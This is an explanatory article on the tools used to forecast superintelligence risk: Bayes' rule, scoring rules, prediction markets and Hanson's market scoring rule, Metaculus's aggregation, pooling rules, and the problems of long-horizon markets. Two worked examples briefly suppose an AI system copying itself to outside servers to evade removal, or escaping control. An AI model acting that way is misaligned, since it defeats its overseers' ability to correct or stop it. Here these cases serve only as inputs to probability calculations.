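# Forecasting Tools for Superintelligence Risk: Prediction Platforms, Bayesian Networks and Structured Elicitation

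## What is a forecast of superintelligence risk, and what tools can produce one?

A forecast of superintelligence risk is a probability that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will cause a catastrophe. ASI means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often ASI leads to disaster, and every forecast rests on judgement. Researchers have three kinds of tool for forming and combining these judgements. Prediction platforms collect many people's forecasts on the same question. Structured elicitation uses a fixed procedure to get probabilities from a group of experts. Bayesian networks compute the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of its causes.

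The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest (*AI as IA*, 2025). Bostrom distinguished it from "domain-specific" superintelligence, such as a chess engine, which vastly surpasses people at one kind of task but has no use outside it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) ranks artificial superintelligence (ASI) above both narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn almost any intellectual task a human can do. The distinction affects forecasts because a question about harm from "AI" also covers disasters that need no superintelligence, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with a chatbot's help, while a question about ASI excludes them.

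### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

There is no agreed size at which a disaster caused by AI counts as a catastrophe. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The same article points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so possibly nothing in recorded history meets the 10% threshold.

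Other definitions require no deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead requires "no clear path to regaining control", and expressly includes cases where people passively cede it. "Existential catastrophe" is also broader than extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, follows Bostrom in counting any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, which includes an irrecoverable collapse with survivors.

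The threshold and date chosen for a forecast can reduce a disagreement or create one. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compared forecasts from people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, and found the two groups roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years (a major fall in population, very low well-being, or extinction), the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, which suggests that much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about the timing and severity of the harm.

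Many widely quoted risk estimates have no time limit. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The question set no deadline, so a researcher who expects ASI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2300 could give the same answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band from an audience at Harvard, which was asked an adapted version with an added parenthesis about AI development being "unimpeded". The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, so the wording explains only an unknown part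 of the gap.

Statements by prominent individuals are even less precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation includes a date or a death toll. Forecasts can also change when others repeat them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from all causes over the coming century at about one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates his figure as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which is a different event over a period about twenty years shorter.

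A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone builds ASI this century, and another gives an unconditional 8%. If the first forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds ASI this century, their unconditional forecast is also 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, leaving aside catastrophes from lesser AI.

### Probability without a track record

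Probability can mean how often something happens over many repetitions, as when geologists estimate the yearly chance of a large asteroid strike from the traces of past ones. It can also mean a degree of belief, which can apply to an event that has never happened. Forecasts of ASI risk can only be degrees of belief. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, observe that humanity has never gone extinct, so extinction has no relative frequency. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

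For other hazards, researchers sometimes extrapolate from smaller events. For instance, they assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law and use it to estimate the chance of a far deadlier attack. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) found one attempt to apply this approach to AI failures, and it produced no probability. Estimates based on historical data still depend on judgement. The paper cites two estimates of the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic through a laboratory accident, which differed by more than seven orders of magnitude even though both teams used the same simple model.

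Degrees of belief still have to obey rules. The central one concerns conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, written P(A | B) and equal to P(A and B) divided by P(B). Bayes' rule follows from that definition and gives the amount by which new evidence E should change belief in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is called her prior. She then considers whether, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and evade removal for a month. She thinks this is 60% likely if the catastrophe is going to occur and 20% likely if it is not. If it happens, her new probability of catastrophe is (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.22, or about 13.6%. If it doesn't happen by 2030, her probability falls to 0.02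 / 0.78, or about 2.6%.

A colleague who reads the evidence the same way but starts at 0.5% ends at only 1.5% when the event happens, so nearly all of the disagreement remains. In most sciences, evidence would accumulate until the starting points hardly mattered. Beard and colleagues note that evidence about existential risk is too sparse for that, so priors have a disproportionate influence on the result.

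### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A scoring rule rewards both calibration and forecasts that separate the rainy days from the dry ones. The rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

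The most common proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 standing for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81. To see why the rule is proper, let the true chance be q and the forecast p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

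The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q.

The same formula is less useful for rare events because it barely penalizes large relative errors. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error worsens her expected score by only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081. Saying 41% when the truth is 50% worsens it by a hundred times as much. A difference as small as 0.000081 is easily hidden by luck. On any one question with a true chance of 1%, the forecaster who says 0.1% beats the one who correctly says 1% in 99 cases out of 100, because the event usually doesn't happen. Over a hundred independent questions of this kind, there is still about a 37% chance that none of the events happens and she scores better on every question. It takes roughly two thousand questions to reliably distinguish the better forecaster's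 lead from noise.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It penalises the tenfold error at 1% nearly as heavily as the error at 50% (expected penalties of about 0.014 and 0.016), which helps when there are many rare events to score. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true, so a good record has to come from other questions.

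### Three kinds of tool

On a prediction platform, many people forecast the same question, and a formula called the pooling rule combines their answers into one forecast. Some platforms are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 12 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 12%, since anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying. Others are polling platforms, where people enter probabilities and the site scores them at resolution, when a stated rule settles the question. Metaculus, which has hosted a question on human extinction by 2100, is a polling platform, although Beard and colleagues class it as a prediction market.

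In structured elicitation, organisers choose a panel of experts, fix the wording of the questions and collect estimates. In many versions, such as the Delphi technique, the experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers. This can draw out judgements that a plain survey would miss. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists tended to dismiss the idea. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, challenged the specialists to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not do the same, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health responses would always be sufficient.

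A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If "someone builds ASI by 2100" and "safety methods work" both point to "catastrophe", the table for catastrophe needs four probabilities, one for each combination of yes and no. The network then calculates an overall probability of catastrophe. A fault tree, an older method from safety engineering, traces a failure back to its causes through "and" and "or" gates, but it handles causes that depend on one another less well. Renooij notes in *Probability elicitation for belief networks* that experts' knowledge and experience are often the only source for a network's probabilities. A network therefore replaces one very large question with many narrower ones that people usually still have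 to answer.

### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues assessed ten methods after reviewing 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method from Very Low to High on four criteria:

- rigour: how well it uses the limited evidence
- uncertainty: how well it handles and reports what nobody knows
- accessibility: whether a small research group could apply it
- utility: how far the results help with policy and communication

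The ratings are the authors' informal judgements. An asterisk marks one that they held with less confidence.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
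| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

"Enhanced solicitation" covers structured elicitation that tries to improve experts' judgements through training, better questions or discussion. It and Bayesian networks rank near the top, above prediction markets. The high ranking of Bayesian networks reflects their promise, as the review found no use of them on existential risk. It also warns that the modeller's choice of priors can significantly affect the result when evidence is sparse, and evidence on ASI is sparse. Work on AI has advanced since 2020. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*,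 a chapter of a master's thesis, presents Bayesian networks as a formal tool for handling the uncertainty in its example, a well-known argument about power-seeking AI.

Of the review's sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. One of the AI sources did so even though it used a formal structure, a fault tree.

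Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had made a similar complaint in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, arguing that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. They compared seven methods, including simple elicitation, Bayesian networks and elicitation anchored on extinction scenarios, on criteria such as effort, transparency and credibility with policymakers. They recommended combining the methods, and proposed showing a panel of experts every method's results before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would make perspectives more alike when they are valuable because they differ, and that fewer researchers would be able to do the work.

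Seth Baum, a risk analyst, replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), he explains that any such probability depends on a minimum severity, which the review had set at the collapse of civilisation. Baum splits the probability into the chance of an initial event and the chance that its harm reaches the minimum. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an AI system escapes control and kills people on a large scale, and a 5% chance that such an event ends civilisation, the risk is 0.5%. If the threshold is instead the death of one-tenth of humanity, and the chance of reaching it is 20%, the risk is 2%. Estimating the second factor requires research on how survivors would cope, which is separate from research on how AI systems fail.

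Baum also found that methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility were rated badly on accessibility, so better numbers take more work. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted this trade-off but argued that the field could easily improve on both counts. Their original review suggests some ways to do so. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of those who had published subjective estimates reported having any. Explaining the reasoning and giving a range also take little extra effort, yet many authors did neither. Beard and colleagues thought this was mainly to protect their reputations, since admitting uncertainty can make an author look less credible and showing the reasoning can reveal that the author is wrong.

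## How do prediction platforms combine many separate forecasts?

Prediction markets and polling platforms both rely on the wisdom of crowds, which means that a combined judgement tends to be more accurate than most of the individual judgements in it. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the site's combined forecast scored in the 99.5th percentile of a large public forecasting contest in 2023.

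### Why a crowd can beat its members

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that divides forecasting performance into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, caused for example by a forecaster's mood that day. Averaging removes much of the noise because accidental overestimates and underestimates offset each other. It removes bias only if some forecasters tend to go too high and others too low. It adds information only if they know different things, for instance if one follows security at AI companies and another the supply of computer chips.

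Part of the benefit is a mathematical certainty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averages five runs of an AI forecasting system, and the paper proves that the average forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the separate scores. The proof works equally well for people. If p̄ is the mean forecast and the outcome is 1 or 0, then

average Brier score = Brier score of p̄ + variance of the forecasts

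Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The mean forecast scores better than the two people do on average, but worse than the person who said 60%. If the first person had copied the second, the variance would have been zero and averaging would not have improved the score.

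Forecasters who read the same articles make similar mistakes even if they don't copy each other. If n forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average zero, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, then the expected squared error of their average forecast is r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single forecaster. Averaging a hundred forecasts therefore cuts the expected squared error to 1% of a single forecaster's if the errors are independent, but only to about 31% if the correlation is 0.3, which three or four independent forecasters could match. The people who forecast ASI risk often know one another and argue over the same few essays, so a large number of forecasts may contain much less evidence than it appears to.

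A crowd can also be less accurate than its members. Beard and colleagues point out that shared biases and groupthink can make a group less accurate as it grows. If 101 independent people each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a misleading argument lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

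### Contracts and order books

A trader who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents by spending 60 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Her purchase pushes the price up, and people who disagree can push it back down by selling. The price therefore combines forecasts without anyone collecting them, and people who stake more have more influence on it.

Many markets match traders through an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. If the highest offer to buy is 58 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 61 cents, the market's probability is between 58% and 61%. The exchange can also create contracts by pairing opposite bets. For example, one trader pays 60 cents for "yes", another pays 40 cents for "no", and the exchange holds the dollar until the question resolves.

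In a market with an order book, every trade needs a buyer and a seller. On an obscure question, a well-informed trader may find nobody to trade with, so her information never affects the price. The economist Robin Hanson calls this the thin market problem. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes a forecasting project called DAGGRE that had about 300 users a month and about 100 open claims about foreign events. With so few users per claim, someone with information to contribute might find no willing buyer or seller.

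### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that will always buy or sell at a price set by a formula. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that his market scoring rules act as a market maker when there are many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule when there are few. Even a lone forecaster can therefore trade and be rewarded for accuracy.

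The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program records the number of shares it has sold on each outcome, q₁, q₂ and so on, and calculates

C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

A trader pays the difference between the value of C after her trade and its value before. The current price of outcome i, which is also the market's probability for it, is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

These prices always add up to 1. The sponsor, who pays for the market, chooses b, and a larger b makes prices harder to move.

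Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so "yes" and "no" both have a price of 50% and C = 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader wants to raise "yes" to 60%. If q is the number of "yes" shares she buys, exp(q/100) must equal 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she buys 100 ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. C rises to 100 ln 2.5, or about 91.6, and she pays the difference, about $22.30. Her average price is about 55 cents a share because the price rose as she bought.

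If the event happens, her shares pay $40.5, for a profit of $18.2. If it doesn't, she loses the $22.3 she paid. Her profit and loss equal 100 ln(0.6/0.5) and 100 ln(0.4/0.5), so her reward is b times the improvement in the market's logarithmic score. If she believes the chance is 60%, she expects to gain about $2.0, and she would expect less if she stopped at any other price. A person who trades once therefore does best by moving the price to her own probability.

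The same property limits the sponsor's loss. If one trader moves the price from 50% to 60%, a second moves it to 80%, and the event happens, their combined profit is 100 ln(0.8/0.5), the same as one trader would have earned by moving it all the way. The sponsor pays only for the net movement from 50% towards the truth, which is at most b ln 2, or about $69.3. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), Hanson says that getting estimates from a group costs no more than getting them from an individual.

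The incentives are much weaker for unlikely events. Suppose a market with b = 100 gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, and a trader believes the correct figure is 0.1%. She would have to spend about $230 on "no" shares to move the price there, and her profit would be about 90 cents if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A tenfold error may persist because few traders find it worth correcting.

The logarithmic rule also has an advantage for linked questions. Hanson shows that it is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged. A trader could raise the probability of catastrophe given ASI without changing the market's probability that someone builds ASI. Some markets use Bayesian networks to keep many such linked prices consistent.

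### How Metaculus weights and scores forecasts

Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, which is a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that the calculation uses only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The weighted median is the probability with half of the total weight on either side.

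With 100 forecasters, the ten most recent forecasts have about 43% of the weight. A few people can therefore move the published number soon after important news, even if everyone else has stopped paying attention. This is useful if they are reacting to new evidence, but the number can also change just because different people have visited the page.

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. In the site's example, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the Community Prediction falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

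The main scores on Metaculus use the logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the case of someone who believes an event is 80% likely. If she enters 80%, she gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of +28. If she exaggerates and enters 90%, her expected score falls to +21.

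The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. It is 100 times the average difference between her logarithmic score and each of theirs, so all the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Both scores are averages over the whole time the question was scheduled to be open, with zeros for the periods when she had no forecast. If an event settles the question early, the remaining time also scores zero. Without this rule, people forecasting a Moon landing before 2030 could gain by starting with a forecast near 100%, because the question can only resolve early if the answer is yes.

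Metaculus accepts probabilities only between 0.1% and 99.9%. This hardly matters for most questions, but someone who thinks the chance of human extinction is one in a million has to enter a number a thousand times higher. Combining forecasts by taking their median limits the distortion, because when the median is above 0.1%, a forecast of 0.1% affects it the same way a lower one would.

Copying is another problem, because a user could do well by submitting the Community Prediction as their own forecast. Metaculus hides that number when a question opens, and keeps it hidden for a significant period on many tournament questions. This encourages people to form their own views first, although they can still read the same news and discuss the question elsewhere.

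### Incentives on different platforms

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets where traders buy and sell through order books. Manifold is a play-money market with an automated market maker whose formula differs from Hanson's. The research organisation RAND runs the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a polling platform like Metaculus. Metaculus rewards forecasters with medals, places on accuracy leaderboards and, in some tournaments, cash prizes.

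The most important difference between markets and medians is how much influence a confident person can have. A commenter quoted in the forum discussion *Metaculus and medians* complains that Metaculus users can't choose the size of their bets, so an expert counts no more than someone making things up. On a market, the expert can stake more, but so can a rich person with a foolish opinion, at least until they run out of money. Under a median, one person with an absurd forecast has little effect.

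Tournament prizes create another incentive. Metaculus divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. If two people finish with totals of 30 and 10, they get 90% and 10% of the money. This rewards people for forecasting early and on every question. A forecaster might also gain by taking risks in a short tournament, since doubling her total can more than double her prize and a very bad total leaves her no worse off than a slightly bad one. Metaculus describes the system as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions for luck to even out.

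Markets and Peer scoring also create different incentives for sharing information. A trader who has bought "yes" shares can profit by publishing her evidence and selling after the price rises. Under Peer scoring, a forecaster who publishes her evidence helps her competitors and lowers her own expected score. Metaculus encourages users to explain their reasoning in comments anyway, and many do because they enjoy it or want to contribute to a public resource.

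### Four pooling rules

A polling platform has to choose a pooling rule, and so does anyone who summarises a survey. The simplest is the mean, the sum of the forecasts divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle forecast when they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

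O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

This is the same as averaging the log-odds. Extremising then pushes the result away from 50% by raising O to a power γ greater than 1, which makes the pooled probability O^γ / (1 + O^γ).

Suppose five people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The table shows the combined forecast each rule produces from these invented numbers, and how it changes if the lowest forecaster switches to 0.001% or the highest to 80%.

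| Rule | Original forecasts | Lowest becomes 0.001% | Highest becomes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.3% | 10.3% | 18.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Extremised, γ = 1.5 | 0.30% | 0.07% | 0.51% |

The five forecasts have a mean of one in ten and a median of one in a hundred, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure as the group's estimate of the risk. A report that gives a pooled probability without naming the rule used to combine the forecasts leaves out something as important as the number of people asked.

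**The mean.** *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) observes that averaging often does better than more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data too closely. It also notes that the mean barely depends on how low a very low forecast is. In the example, one person's estimate fell a hundredfold and the mean barely changed. This insensitivity makes sense if the forecasters have rival theories, exactly one of which is right, and nobody can tell which. If each of the five theories has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of the five forecasts, and the theory that gives a 40% chance contributes eight percentage points by itself.

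One wild or careless forecast can't move the **median** far. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean on forecasting-tournament questions with thirty forecasts each. But the median doesn't reflect how far away the other forecasts are. In the example, the two highest forecasters could both switch to 99% and the median would still be 1%. Whether that is a strength depends on whether their high estimates come from carelessness or knowledge.

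*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes taking the **geometric mean of odds** as averaging the experts' evidence. This rule also gives the same answer whether a group pools its forecasts before or after learning something new, as long as everyone agrees on the strength of the new evidence. Suppose two people give a catastrophe 1% and 50%, and then learn something five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each person's odds by five. The geometric mean of odds gives 33% in either order, while the ordinary mean of the probabilities gives 63% if they pool first and 44% if they update first. However, the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low forecasts. If a single person enters 0%, the pooled probability is 0% unless someone else has entered 100%.

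*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) shows that when forecasters' judgements are independent given the outcome, the correct method is to add their evidence, not average it. Yet advocates of averaging log-odds defend it by assuming this independence, along with good calibration, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). Averaging suits forecasters who have all seen the same evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists two reports that repeat the same evidence as a case in which the geometric rule is exact. Real forecasters are usually between these two cases, with some shared evidence and some of their own.

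If several people independently reach 70% for different reasons, the combined evidence should justify more than 70%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines extremising as shifting the average towards its nearest extreme, 0% or 100%, and notes that it is widely used to improve simple averages. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites two 2014 studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The best amount of extremising, set by γ, depends on how underconfident the forecasters are and how much information they share, and nobody can measure either on a question like human extinction. Extremising also has less private information to recover on a public platform where people see each other's forecasts.

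For rare events, extremising can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two people start from the same 1% base rate for a catastrophe, and each finds separate evidence that raises their probability to 5%. The correct calculation counts the base rate once and adds both pieces of evidence:

pooled log-odds = base-rate log-odds + the change each person's evidence made

Suppose the base rate for a catastrophe is 1%, and two people with independent evidence each forecast 5%. Each person's evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so the combined forecast should be about 21.5%. The geometric mean of the odds stays at 5%. Extremising with γ = 2 lowers it to about 0.3%, which is below the base rate even though both people found evidence of danger. This happens because extremising moves forecasts away from 50%, so two forecasts of 5% count as strong evidence against a catastrophe. *Prior-Agnostic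 Robust Forecast Aggregation* calls this double-counting the prior. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) avoids the problem by including the base rate in its formula, and considers when to move a forecast the opposite way, which it calls anti-extremising. For ASI, however, forecasters disagree about the base rate.

Tournament results provide limited guidance on which rule to use, because the rules give similar answers on ordinary questions. For forecasts of 30%, 50% and 60%, the mean is 46.7%, the median is 50% and the geometric mean of odds is 46.3%. A rule could do slightly better on hundreds of such questions and still be badly wrong when forecasts range from 0.1% to 40%. Publishing every forecast, or at least the results of several rules, is safer.

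Platforms can also give more weight to better forecasters. Alongside its Community Prediction, Metaculus used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which used a model to weight and calibrate each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

### Why medians do not combine

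A single forecaster can multiply her probability that someone builds ASI by her probability of human extinction if they do, and get her overall risk. Beard and colleagues warn that this fails for a group's medians. An invented example with three forecasters shows how large the error can be:

| Forecaster | ASI is built | Extinction, if ASI is built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
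| B | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 1% |

The product of the first two medians is 10%, but the median forecast that both events will happen is 1%. The 50% came from B and the 20% from C, so the 10% combines two opinions that no single person holds together. The product can also be too low, depending on whether the people who expect ASI are the ones who fear it.

Other pooling rules have the same problem to a lesser degree. In this example, multiplying the mean forecasts gives 12.2%, while the mean forecast for both events happening is 10.6%. The geometric mean of odds gives 5.0% and 3.2%, respectively.

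Median probabilities can also fail to sum to 100% when exactly one of several scenarios must happen. Suppose there are three such scenarios, and each of three forecasters gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is 10%, for a total of 30%. Metaculus warns that, for this reason, the Community Predictions in its question groups need not sum to 100%, and it offers a multiple-choice format in which they do.

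An organiser can avoid these errors by asking each person for both probabilities, multiplying them to get that person's overall risk, and then pooling the results. This requires the individual answers, so a reader who has only the published medians for the two questions cannot work out the group's view of the combined risk.

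## Can platforms handle a question that resolves in decades, or that nobody would survive?

Prediction platforms reward people when a question resolves. For a question about human extinction by 2100, the reward is 74 years away, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be alive to receive it.

### Money locked up for decades

A trader who buys a contract that pays out in 2100 can't use that money until then unless she sells the contract. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents in 2026. A contract that pays $1 in 2100 if an event with a 10% chance happens is therefore worth about half a cent. Someone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by a factor of about 18.

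An exchange could not sell the "yes" contract at half a cent anyway, because the buyers of "yes" and "no" must together put up the full dollar. The "no" contract is worth only about 4.9 cents, so the two traders would be paying $1 for a pair worth 5.5 cents. Even a trader who is certain of the outcome should pay no more than 5.5 cents for the winning side. Any price between 5.5 and 94.5 cents could therefore go uncorrected, because that trader would earn more by putting the money in a savings account.

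Waiting costs traders less over shorter periods, but it affects buyers of "yes" and "no" unequally. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model of this by the economist Werner Antweiler. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the price is two cents too low, "yes" costs 18 cents and buying it gives an expected return of 11.1%. If the price is two cents too high, "no" costs 78 cents and buying it returns only about 2.5%. Traders therefore have less reason to correct prices that are too high, so unlikely events end up overpriced.

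Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening within two years, and a "yes" contract trades at 7 cents. A "no" contract costs 93 cents and is worth 98 cents on average, a gain of 5.4%. Two years of interest at 4% would give 8.2% with no risk. The market price overstates the danger more than threefold, but a trader who bets against it can expect to earn less than she would by leaving her money in the bank.

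Page and Clemen (2013) found this kind of bias in more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange. According to Maresca's account, prices of 20 and 80 cents were wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when a market had more than 100 days left, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Part of the error may arise because traders usually have less information about distant events. We also can't learn much from these results about markets that last decades. When Maresca extended their statistical model to two years, it implied biases of more than 30 points for events with true probabilities of 5% and 95%, which Maresca considers implausible.

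The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the money traders have committed. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by February 2026 they were paying 3.25% and 4% respectively. Few long-term markets have resolved since the payments began, so Maresca tested the idea in 400 simulated markets. In each one, ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2 received partial information about an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. The markets resolved after either four days or two years, and some paid interest while others did not.

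The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of pricing bias, compared with about 6 points in an extended version of Antweiler's model. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year markets from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging, but Maresca dropped the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely entered the market, so the experiment excludes the people a long wait deters most.

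Interest at 4% also compensates only people who would otherwise have kept their money in something like a savings account. Maresca assumes that shares return 10% a year on average. By 2100, a dollar growing at 10% would be worth about 63 times as much as a dollar growing at 4%.

Another remedy is to make contracts easy to resell. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a platform devoted to predictions about the coming decades, borrows standard contracts and transferable positions from futures markets. A trader could buy in 2026 and sell in 2030 if new evidence had moved the price in her favour. But she would still need a buyer, who would face a 70-year wait, and that would make the thin market problem worse.

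Polling platforms such as Metaculus don't lock up capital, because forecasting on them is free. But a good score in 2100 is little reward for someone who will probably be dead by then, so these forecasts depend on people caring about the answer for other reasons.

### Bets that nobody can collect

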